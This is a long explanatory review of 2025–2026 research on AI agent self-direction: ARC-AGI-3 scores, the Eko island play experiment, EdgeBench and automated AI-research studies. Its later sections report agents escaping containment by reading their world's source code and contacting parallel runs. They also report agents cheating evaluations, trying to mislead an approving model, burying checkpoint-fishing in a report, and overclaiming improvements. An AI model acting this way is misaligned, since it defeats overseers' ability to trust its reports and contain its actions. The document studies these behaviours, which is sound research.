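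Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, The Decoder reported. The ARC Prize Foundation then analysed 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Opus 4.7 failed at the task cd82. It had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated the container, and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern.

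The harness was partly responsible for the models' low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the effect of keeping a model's earlier reasoning and condensing long histories. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the game cd82, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The foundation now reports two scores, each from a different harness. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features designed by the model's provider, which for OpenAI's models means preserving hidden reasoning between moves. The table gives the best results for GPT-6 Astra from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and newer results from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

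| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Frontier models can therefore find hidden goals in small, unfamiliar games, often in fewer actions than people.

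ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the skills the benchmark tests, but the agent only has to identify a goal that a designer has set. Finishing a level also confirms that the player guessed the goal correctly, a check that a plant-disease researcher choosing a project doesn't have. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have closed-ended mechanics and goals. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

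### Inventing tasks on request

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) told an agent to propose its own task whenever a user hadn't supplied one. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. It could list, read and write files, and it kept a long-term memory in one of them.

The agent was very good at solving the tasks it set itself, but they were mostly beginners' programming exercises. Over several runs without supervision, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for recognising square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such tasks are common in training data.

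The agent repeated some tasks because it kept poor notes. It sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, or saved the result without the task, and then proposed the same task in the next run. Its tasks varied most when the researchers encouraged it to store each task with its actions and their outcome. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent adjusted its next task but didn't save the request, so the effect soon wore off.

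The prompt also had a large influence. The agent explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones.

These are informal observations of one model, which was small even by 2025 standards. Nachkov and colleagues suggest the model had probably been trained only to solve tasks, not to generate them. They think reinforcement learning could train agents to choose tasks, as it has trained them to reason.

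### Ten cycles without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) included in the agent's prompt the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want", although the prompt also described the agent as designed for continuous exploration. Each run had ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the agent wrote a private note to read at the start of the next. The agent had a memory store and could send messages to a human operator, but it couldn't run code.

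Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the runs into three patterns.

| Model | Building projects | Experimenting on itself | Philosophising about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent spent its run on a search algorithm inspired by ants. Its simulated ants would leave warning signals as well as trails for others to follow. The agent worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. Since it couldn't run the program, it traced the program's steps in its reasoning and found four bugs.

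A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its ninth cycle by messaging the operator. It read its own notes instead, and then revised its experiment to predict only the type of action it would take. An Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to its own identity.

The consistency of GPT-5, o3 and Opus is weaker evidence that models have stable tendencies than it seems. Szeider kept the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, between 0 and 0.2 for every model, which partly explains why the runs were similar. The agents also had little to investigate. With only a notebook and an operator to talk to, they could write about themselves or about things they learned in training, and the three patterns are roughly what one would expect from those options. Szeider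 attributes the patterns to training data, not to real self-awareness.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran 13 copies of an embodied agent called Eko, each alone on its own copy of a simulated island. Eko consists of Opus 4.7 and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, with a few additions. The island has platforms of various heights, the tallest of which is called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. It receives every object's position, size and colour as text, but no images.

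The experiment lasted 30 hours, and each hour went like this:

1. A program starts a session with the word "Begin". Eko reads its files, which include a record of past events and a collection of facts and techniques.
2. Eko acts on the island. Whenever it stops, the program asks it to continue doing whatever it wants.
3. Five minutes before the hour ends, the program tells Eko to update its files.
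4. The program clears the model's context and returns the island to its original state. Only the files remain.

Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, some in the first few hours and one not until the thirtieth hour. Four built towers at least ten blocks tall. Agents also bowled the rock at cubes, threw cubes at the ring as if it were a basketball hoop, and arranged cubes into letters and pictures. The ninth agent spent most of an hour spelling out its name. It later threw the ring into the ocean by accident and built a heart in memory of the ring.

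Some agents did simple experiments. The ninth agent noticed that blocks went unusually high when it threw them in mid-jump, and suspected that they picked up its speed. If so, a block thrown upwards while the agent was falling should rise less than one thrown from the ground. The agent tried this, found that the block peaked at a height of 8.07 instead of 8.77, and saved the result. This comes close to the first four commitments Amayuelas and colleagues set for curiosity, since the agent made a prediction, acted to test it and kept what it learned.

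The tenth agent, Eko, wrote a program for juggling two blocks, recorded ten successful cycles and built a monument to the achievement. When it tried 50 cycles, the program reported 50 successes in 2.4 seconds, which was impossible because a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. Eko worked out that the program was grabbing each block again just after releasing it, so it cancelled the record and tried again with stricter rules. It had chosen the goal itself and corrected its own test of success without being asked. Other agents were less careful. One concluded that the ring flew well because of its aerodynamic shape, but the simulation has no aerodynamics.

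### Did the activity teach them anything?

Cloos and colleagues then assigned each agent four tasks, with an hour and a fresh island for each task. They compared the 13 experienced agents with 13 that had the same model and harness but empty memory files.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
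| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores overall, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Every tower was taller than 4 blocks |

The island starts with twelve cubes, enough for two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to know that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. The designers included this rule to see if agents would find it, and almost all 13 did during their 30 hours. One inexperienced agent found it during the test. It built two towers, decided this was the maximum, kept exploring and saw a new cube appear beside the rock. It ended up with at least five towers.

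In the throwing task, a vertical throw from the ground falls short even at full speed, but a throw in mid-jump goes much higher. Six agents discovered this. The designers hadn't known their simulator allowed it. OpenAI's Codex had added the rule when it wrote the island's code, although the designers' instructions hadn't mentioned it. The agents had therefore found a rule already in the code rather than a new principle, but they couldn't see the code and had to work out the rule by experiment.

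The tests show that 30 hours of unassigned activity can leave an agent better at tasks it wasn't preparing for. The comparison group had no practice, so the tests don't establish whether free activity teaches more than assigned practice. If someone had told Eko to spend 30 hours finding out how every object worked, its notes might have been at least as useful.

### Erasing memories

The two groups differed only in their files, so the files must account for any real difference between them. To find out which parts of the files mattered, Cloos and colleagues chose three experienced agents and made a copy of each with every mention of one piece of knowledge removed. They ran the original and the edited copy five times on each task.

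- Without the rock technique, the second agent built two towers on average instead of six. Its scores on the other three tasks didn't change.
- Without the mid-jump technique, the first agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. It also put more objects there in the placing task, probably because it went back to carrying them, which is slower but more reliable.
- The seventh agent's notes claimed that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this false belief, it built taller towers.

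This is stronger evidence than the comparison between groups. An agent that knows about the rock might also have better notes on everything else, which could explain its success. The edited copy uses the same model and otherwise identical notes, so a change in performance can be traced to the missing text. The fall to two towers is especially convincing because the original twelve cubes allow exactly two.

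Repeating the tests five times doesn't make the evidence much broader, because all five runs used the same agent's notes. Cloos and colleagues also chose these three agents because their notes contained something worth removing. The experiment shows that written notes can carry a skill or an error into later work, but not how often this happens.

False beliefs can also stop an agent from gathering the evidence that would correct them. The twelfth agent recorded that jumping was useless for climbing, marked this as verified, and advised itself not to waste time trying. It never got onto a raised platform during its 30 hours or in the tests, while other agents climbed by jumping. A person might have exposed the mistake by giving it a climbing task during those 30 hours.

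### How much came from the agent?

The standard prompt described Eko's character: "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." An agent that explores after reading this is arguably following an instruction. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without the description and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

This makes it unlikely that the description alone produced the behaviour, but the agents still received other prompts. The program still prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. The memory file template included suggestions to mark hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them, which could easily encourage an agent to run experiments. Also, only five runs used the shorter prompt, and Cloos and colleagues compared the range of activities but not how much those agents learned.

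The choice of model mattered more. Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 had the full prompt but did far fewer things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing files, but they also ran in a different harness, Codex, so the model may not be the only cause. In Szeider's experiment, GPT-5 gave itself projects in every run, so a tendency in one setting may not carry over to another, or to a later model in the same family.

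The same model, Opus 4.7, acted as the agents and classified their activities. It chose labels such as "mandala" and "bowling" from a list the researchers had made after watching recordings. Such a list can make loosely organised behaviour look more purposeful, and it leaves no way to record other kinds of activity. Recordings independently confirm some of the claims, such as which agents climbed the Spire, and the four tests have numerical scores that don't depend on the labels.

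Whether the activity counts as play depends more on a model's judgement. Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play: rules the agent imposes on itself, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that it pursues for their own sake and drops easily. In one example, an agent placed eight cubes in a ring and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. A newer model, Opus 5, identified such episodes in the first ten hours of each run and scored them without being told which model had produced them. Only physical actions counted, not an agent's claims to be having fun.

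Total scores rose from Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested, through Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7, which scored about five times as high as Haiku on each sign. The totals add up all of an agent's episodes, so Opus could have scored higher by doing more overall, by doing more playful things, or both. Opus 4.7 is also newer than the other two models, so size may not explain the whole difference. The study does not claim that Eko enjoyed any of it.

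Variety declined in some of the long runs. From hour 15, the ninth agent made one ground pattern an hour, including a sundial, a star and several constellations. The twelfth agent made a figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Each time, it read a list of its earlier figures and built a shape that was missing. Cloos and colleagues count this as repetition with variation. The behavior also resembles that of the household robot with its cutlery, since each arrangement was new and achievable but didn't lead to anything harder. The island may partly explain this. It has few objects, and the hourly reset destroyed everything an agent built, so agents couldn't expand earlier structures into larger ones.

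Clearing the context every hour also helped keep the agents active. In longer sessions, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, even though the harness summarised their history when it grew too long. The 30-hour run therefore consisted of 30 one-hour sessions connected by notes, and a program restarted the agent whenever it considered itself finished. Opus 4.7 could think of things to do when prompted to continue, but it needed these resets and restarts to keep going for 30 hours.

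### Play and instructions

Cloos and colleagues suggest that a period of play could prepare agents for later work, as childhood does for people. They also warn that self-initiated activity can conflict with following instructions and weaken oversight of agents. Training an agent only to play could make these problems worse. They recommend developing play alongside existing safety methods, with extra monitoring, and allowing it only in places built for it, so not when an agent is driving a car on the road.

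Their early runs show why containment matters, since agents that explore whatever they can reach will also explore things their operators forgot to close off. Before the researchers isolated the agents from the rest of the computer, some read the source code that defined their world. Others found parallel runs and began interacting with them. Agents also inferred from the surrounding folders that they were part of an experiment, and wrote notes about what it might be testing. No assigned task required any of this.

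In Szeider's experiment, by contrast, no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. That is only mildly reassuring, because those agents had nothing to explore beyond a memory store and an operator.

A separate sandbox for play would reduce these risks, but it wouldn't show whether an agent can stop playing when someone needs it to work. After 30 hours on the island, the agents pursued the goals they were given in the one-hour tests. But they received those goals at the start of a new session, after their previous activity had ended. Apart from the hourly request to update its files, nobody interrupted Eko during an activity it had chosen.

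## Does this research supply the missing skills? The arguments premise by premise

Eko invented games, tested its guesses about the island and kept useful notes, but a program had to restart it every hour. Optimists can cite the experiment as evidence that the parts of self-direction already work in a frontier model, while pessimists can point to how much people still have to provide. Each reading depends on several premises, some much better supported than others. Agents might also become self-directed simply because models keep improving, with or without special open-ended algorithms.

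### The argument that the parts are ready

1. Each of the six skills has a mechanism that works.
2. The mechanisms carry over to frontier models.
3. Researchers can combine them in one system.

If all three premises are true, open-ended learning supplies what frontier agents lack. Hughes and colleagues come close to this position. They expect the fastest route to superhuman intelligence to combine foundation models with open-ended algorithms. Clune proposed a similar combination in 2019 and co-founded Recursive, which is trying to build one. They all treat the combined system as a future goal.

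**Most of the skills have a mechanism.** PowerPlay proposes and checks its own tasks, ACCEL finds levels of the right difficulty, and ASPIRE stores repairs for later use. Amayuelas and colleagues deny that current agents are curious, but accept that each ingredient of curiosity exists in older research. The obvious objection is that no mechanism reliably judges worth. In the Picbreeder replication, models covered the range of pictures people made only with the help of uninterpretable noise, and models barely beat chance on *TASTE*.

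One reply is that an agent able to try many ideas with little effort may need only a crude filter. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested such a filter on agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of language models. In two runs, a judging model rejected any proposal that wasn't novel enough. This made the agents' ideas more original but not reliably better. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for human researchers' ideas. In a separate behavioural audit, however, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

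**Do the mechanisms carry over?** Amayuelas and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they do. The robots in early curiosity research started out knowing nothing, chose from a fixed set of actions and learned to predict whatever happened next around them. A language-model agent starts out knowing a great deal, can write any command and has to decide what is worth predicting. When it does well, that may be because of its pretraining rather than anything it has just learned.

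*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) provides a partial answer. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, software, office work, formal mathematics and games. Agents work on each for at least 12 hours, submit attempts to a hidden judge and receive feedback. On 17 tasks, the researchers tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 did better with 12 continuous hours than with six separate two-hour runs, with everything erased between runs and only the best result counted. It averaged 43.0 out of 100 in the continuous run and 36.1 in the separate ones. The total time was the same, so the difference is good evidence that the agent built on its experience.

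But Opus 4.8 did this with ordinary files and a long context, without a skill library or a reward for curiosity. So the result shows that a frontier model can keep and use what it learns during a task, but not that this ability came from open-ended learning research.

### Two research projects without a score to raise

The premise that researchers can combine the parts is the hardest to test, because few experiments use all the skills at once. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer than most to doing so. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent that couldn't see the paper. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the kind it was built to handle.

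The agents ran on Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and web access. They could also send drafts to AI reviewers. Researchers who had written the original papers then marked the agents' two papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents could handle the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. They went wrong when early results were disappointing. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, abandoned them all within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. David Africa, who marked the personas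 paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

The AI reviewer built into the harness never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents needed to redesign their experiments in response, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. They also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. These agents could propose hypotheses, test them and get a fair verdict, but they couldn't use a bad verdict to make a better plan.

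A defender of the argument could reply that the harness lacked an archive, one of the field's most useful components. The Darwin Gödel Machine hardly improved without its archive, which kept weaker designs available as starting points. An archive of abandoned hypotheses, with a rule for returning to them, might have helped here too. But the agents could already start afresh by handing the problem to a subagent with an empty context, and they rarely did. An archive also needs a way to rank its contents, and the reviewer's verdicts would have been little help because nearly every draft received the same one. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the reviewer was recognising bad papers or would have rejected anything.

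The study has other limits. It covers only two papers, the markers knew that an AI had written them, and newer models have since appeared. Some of the researchers had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. The first agent had left most of its budget unused, while this one used all of it in just over two days, but it otherwise failed in much the same ways.

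Before the runs, 12 collaborators predicted the results. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so the rejections were not very surprising. But the collaborators were much too pessimistic about engineering. Nine of the 11 who answered the question about it expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

### The argument that the research shows how hard the skills are

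1. Long runs level off.
2. People supply the space of tasks, the verifier or the sense of what is interesting.
3. Systems succeed mainly where someone can check the answer.

On this view, decades of work have located the difficulty but not removed it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) hold a version of the third premise. They see a "growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". All three worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which argues that agents can't choose hypotheses by hill-climbing (repeatedly making changes that raise a score). They are writing about frontier agents in general, but their argument applies equally to open-ended learning systems that depend on a score.

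**Levelling off.** *EdgeBench* shows the pattern clearly. The table gives Opus 4.8's average score over all 134 tasks.

| Hours worked | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 100 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 |

The researchers found that this formula fits the average for every model they tested:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time worked, S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of S_max, and β sets how steeply the score rises. With S_max = 55, t_mid = 0.8 hours and β = 1, the formula reproduces all six scores in the table to within half a point. If the same curve continued, another 12 hours would add less than two points.

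To explain the shape, the researchers treat a task as a network of small achievements, some of which make others easier. If x is the share of them that the agent has unlocked, then:

dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress is slow when x is small, because the agent has little to build on, and when x is close to 1, because little is left to find. The equation uses the logarithm of time because the researchers assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching required.

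The best objection is that any agent would level off on these tasks, as would a person who spent a month on one, because each has a fixed maximum score. The sensible response to a flat curve is to find a new task, which *EdgeBench* doesn't allow. R-Zero's self-play and AdA are better evidence for the premise because they had new tasks available and slowed down anyway. But R-Zero used small models, and AdA's tasks were all built from the same few parts, so a frontier agent in a richer environment may not plateau in the same way.

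Agents' habits may also explain part of the levelling. *Open-Endedness Bench* analysed records of 119 research runs on 12 tasks. On 9 of the 10 tasks that allowed the comparison, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did, so a long run doesn't have to become a series of small adjustments. The causation could go either way, because a good start may have given the best runs more to explore.

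### Who chooses the problems

The second premise, that people supply the essential choices, holds for AI's best-known research achievements. Chen and colleagues picked ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and the benchmarks for measuring them. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote training methods, tested each on a small model and shared their results. The agents beat the best human method on all seven failures for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

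In another experiment, more relevant to self-direction, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Agents may therefore no longer need help deciding what to try when someone else has chosen the problem and made it measurable. But they tended to choose the same thing. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one basic technique from the existing literature. Chen and colleagues also point out that the agents have nothing to work towards if a failure has no benchmark, and new or rare failures may not have one.

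The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a more spectacular example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The problem dated from 1859, and mathematicians agreed that it was important. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude needed extraordinary mathematical ability, but it didn't have to decide what was worth proving or what would count as success.

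Everyday research is harder to assess. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

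Anthropic produced the estimate by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouping them into 542 categories. One copy of Claude investigated how staff and AI did each kind of task, and another rated the degree of automation. Claude's ratings of its own contribution may be wrong, and the method starts from tasks that somebody had already decided to do. An index built this way could therefore reach 100% even if people still decided which tasks to do next.

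Narayanan expects something like this. In a comment on Anthropic's chart, he argues that AI will take over any work that people can specify as a task, leaving people the essential work in between that is hard to specify. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. He cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast last year as before, and that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. AI can speed up research that much without choosing its direction.

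People also work on problems chosen by others. A doctoral student may get a topic from a supervisor, and a mathematician is no less respected for working on a conjecture from 1859. Companies may choose their agents' problems because they want particular results, not because the agents would choose badly. So we can't tell what agents are able to do from who chose their problems. Tests that left the choice to an agent are more informative. In Aspire and RSI-Env, agents given only a broad aim often picked poor measures of progress or lost abilities they were supposed to keep.

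### Success where answers can be checked

Good evidence supports the premise that systems succeed mainly on checkable problems, but part of the pattern may come from how researchers measure success. It might take years for anyone to notice that an agent had chosen an excellent research direction, while a benchmark score is available immediately. For example, MINT Research reports that the company Weco announced "the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement" after its agent spent eight unattended days rebuilding its own research harness. The system kept the changes that scored better on separate benchmarks, so it had a measure of success from the start.

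A measure of success is also not enough by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. They compared the results with SDPO, a technique recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a score to raise. Sol achieved at most 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

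Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper also failed to match its result, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. Lack of taste can't explain these failures, because the agents already had a good idea to work from. This casts some doubt on the account from Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents can do the engineering and fail only at the thinking around it.

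Outside checks also matter because agents' own reports are unreliable. In the runs that *Open-Endedness Bench* analysed, only 16% to 29% of the improvements agents claimed were real when checked against the logged results. In coding or model training, a program that compares claims with the log can correct many such errors. In work without a clear measure, a similar error could mislead both the agent and its supervisor for weeks.

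It is harder to show that the chasm is growing than that it exists. Researchers would need to measure open-ended work at several times, and Kapoor and colleagues offer only their first results. If scores on verifiable tasks rise while nobody repeats the open-ended test, the chasm will appear to grow whether or not it is growing. Owen and Bye describe recent progress as "exceptionally fast" and say that current models score far better on their test than models would have a year earlier. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly, which should show whether the chasm is growing.

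### The argument that special algorithms are unnecessary

Self-direction might also arrive without any help from open-ended algorithms:

1. The skills involved improve as models become more capable.
2. This improvement will extend to choosing goals and judging their worth.
3. A capable model in an ordinary harness will then gain little from special open-ended algorithms.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides some support for the first premise. Kirgis and colleagues note that the essay treats Claude's rising success rate on open-ended coding sessions as evidence of progress towards self-improvement.

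*EdgeBench* provides more direct evidence. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which different models made similar first attempts, scoring about 7 out of 100, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Across the leading models, it doubled roughly every three months. A larger share of the newer models' attempts improved on their previous best score, so the increase did not come only from submitting more attempts.

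The objection is that these agents were learning to do what a judge wanted, which may have little to do with choosing goals. Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar limit when they compared their main runs with pilot runs in which Opus 4.8 didn't use extended reasoning. The main runs produced better literature reviews and clearer papers, but the main failures remained. Ability still improved on some parts of an open-ended project, so the first premise is at least partly true.

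We have less reason to expect taste to improve in the same way. Newer and stronger models weren't reliably better at breeding pictures or on *TASTE*, and no program can mark a choice of research question the way it can mark mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might use AI reviewers' verdicts as rewards, because the reviewers seemed better at recognising weak papers than the agents were at writing good ones. Someone would first have to show that the reviewers can recognise good papers too. Even then, a model might learn to satisfy the reviewers instead of doing better research, as the proposer did in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

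Narayanan's view is useful here because he is sceptical of forecasts of explosive progress. According to MINT Research, he doubts that recursive self-improvement can come "simply by hill climbing at scale", but is "very open" to the possibility that limits in judgment and creativity will shift quickly. His openness is a reason to take the second premise seriously, though it isn't evidence that these limits have begun to shift.

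Two results support the claim that special algorithms would add little. On 42 *EdgeBench* tasks, a version of Opus 4.8 that could read a million tokens at once stayed 4 to 6 points ahead of a version limited to 200,000, although both could keep notes in files. A larger context window can therefore partly replace a specially designed memory. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents that explored a wider range of ideas did no better at raising their scores.

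Both results come from tasks with informative scores, where even Lehman and Stanley would expect a direct search to work. Kirgis and colleagues' projects are closer to Lehman and Stanley's deceptive goals, since weak early results led the agents to drop their most ambitious ideas. A defender of the general-capability argument could answer that a good enough model would notice the problem and build itself an archive. In mid-2026, models apparently couldn't yet do this. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to fix the harness using logs of the pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on single examples and didn't solve the underlying problems.

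The two sides may also be harder to separate than the argument assumes. A company that trains a model on problems of medium difficulty is using an automatic curriculum, so part of what looks like general capability could come from ideas developed in open-ended learning. A cleaner test would run one model twice on the same open-ended question with the same budget, once in a plain harness and once with an archive and a rule for revisiting old ideas.

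### Danger without self-chosen goals

An agent doesn't have to choose its own goals to be dangerous. Suppose a company tells an agent to make its next model as capable as possible. The agent still has to choose subgoals, find resources and decide which rules matter. If it decides that a safety check is an obstacle, having a person set the original goal doesn't provide any protection.

Agents with assigned goals already do small things of this kind. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the model that approved their plans. One agent planned to copy a forbidden benchmark's format and noted how it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". In Owen and Bye's test, Fable 5 described some repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned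 them only in passing in its report.

More freedom doesn't necessarily lead to more cheating. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to game the evaluation in their open-ended projects, although the agents had an AI reviewer they could have tried to deceive. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents misreported results in five cases, but the main agent caught every one. With so few runs, this is only mildly reassuring.

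Self-chosen goals do make an agent harder to test, because nobody can list them beforehand. When people assign the goals, a company can refuse the worst ones and test how the agent behaves on the rest. Some of Eko's early copies, by contrast, read their world's source code without being asked. Poor taste is also a weak safeguard. It may stop an agent from running a good research programme, but many harmful acts, such as breaking into a computer or copying a file, have results that are easy to check. Agents could be dangerous at these even if open-ended work remains hard for them.

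Narayanan thinks the important boundary is self-improvement that runs without people. He argues that people needn't approve every task as long as they oversee the process at enough points, and that regulation would do better to target a fully closed loop than a threshold of computing power. His emphasis is on supervision rather than on where a goal came from.

IT之家 reports Anthropic's figures on the supervision of its agents. In August 2026, one monitoring system checked more than a billion of the agents' actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people examine roughly the 50 most urgent. Almost all of the oversight is therefore automatic, and its value depends on whether the monitoring models recognise a harmful plan that an agent presents as part of an assigned task.
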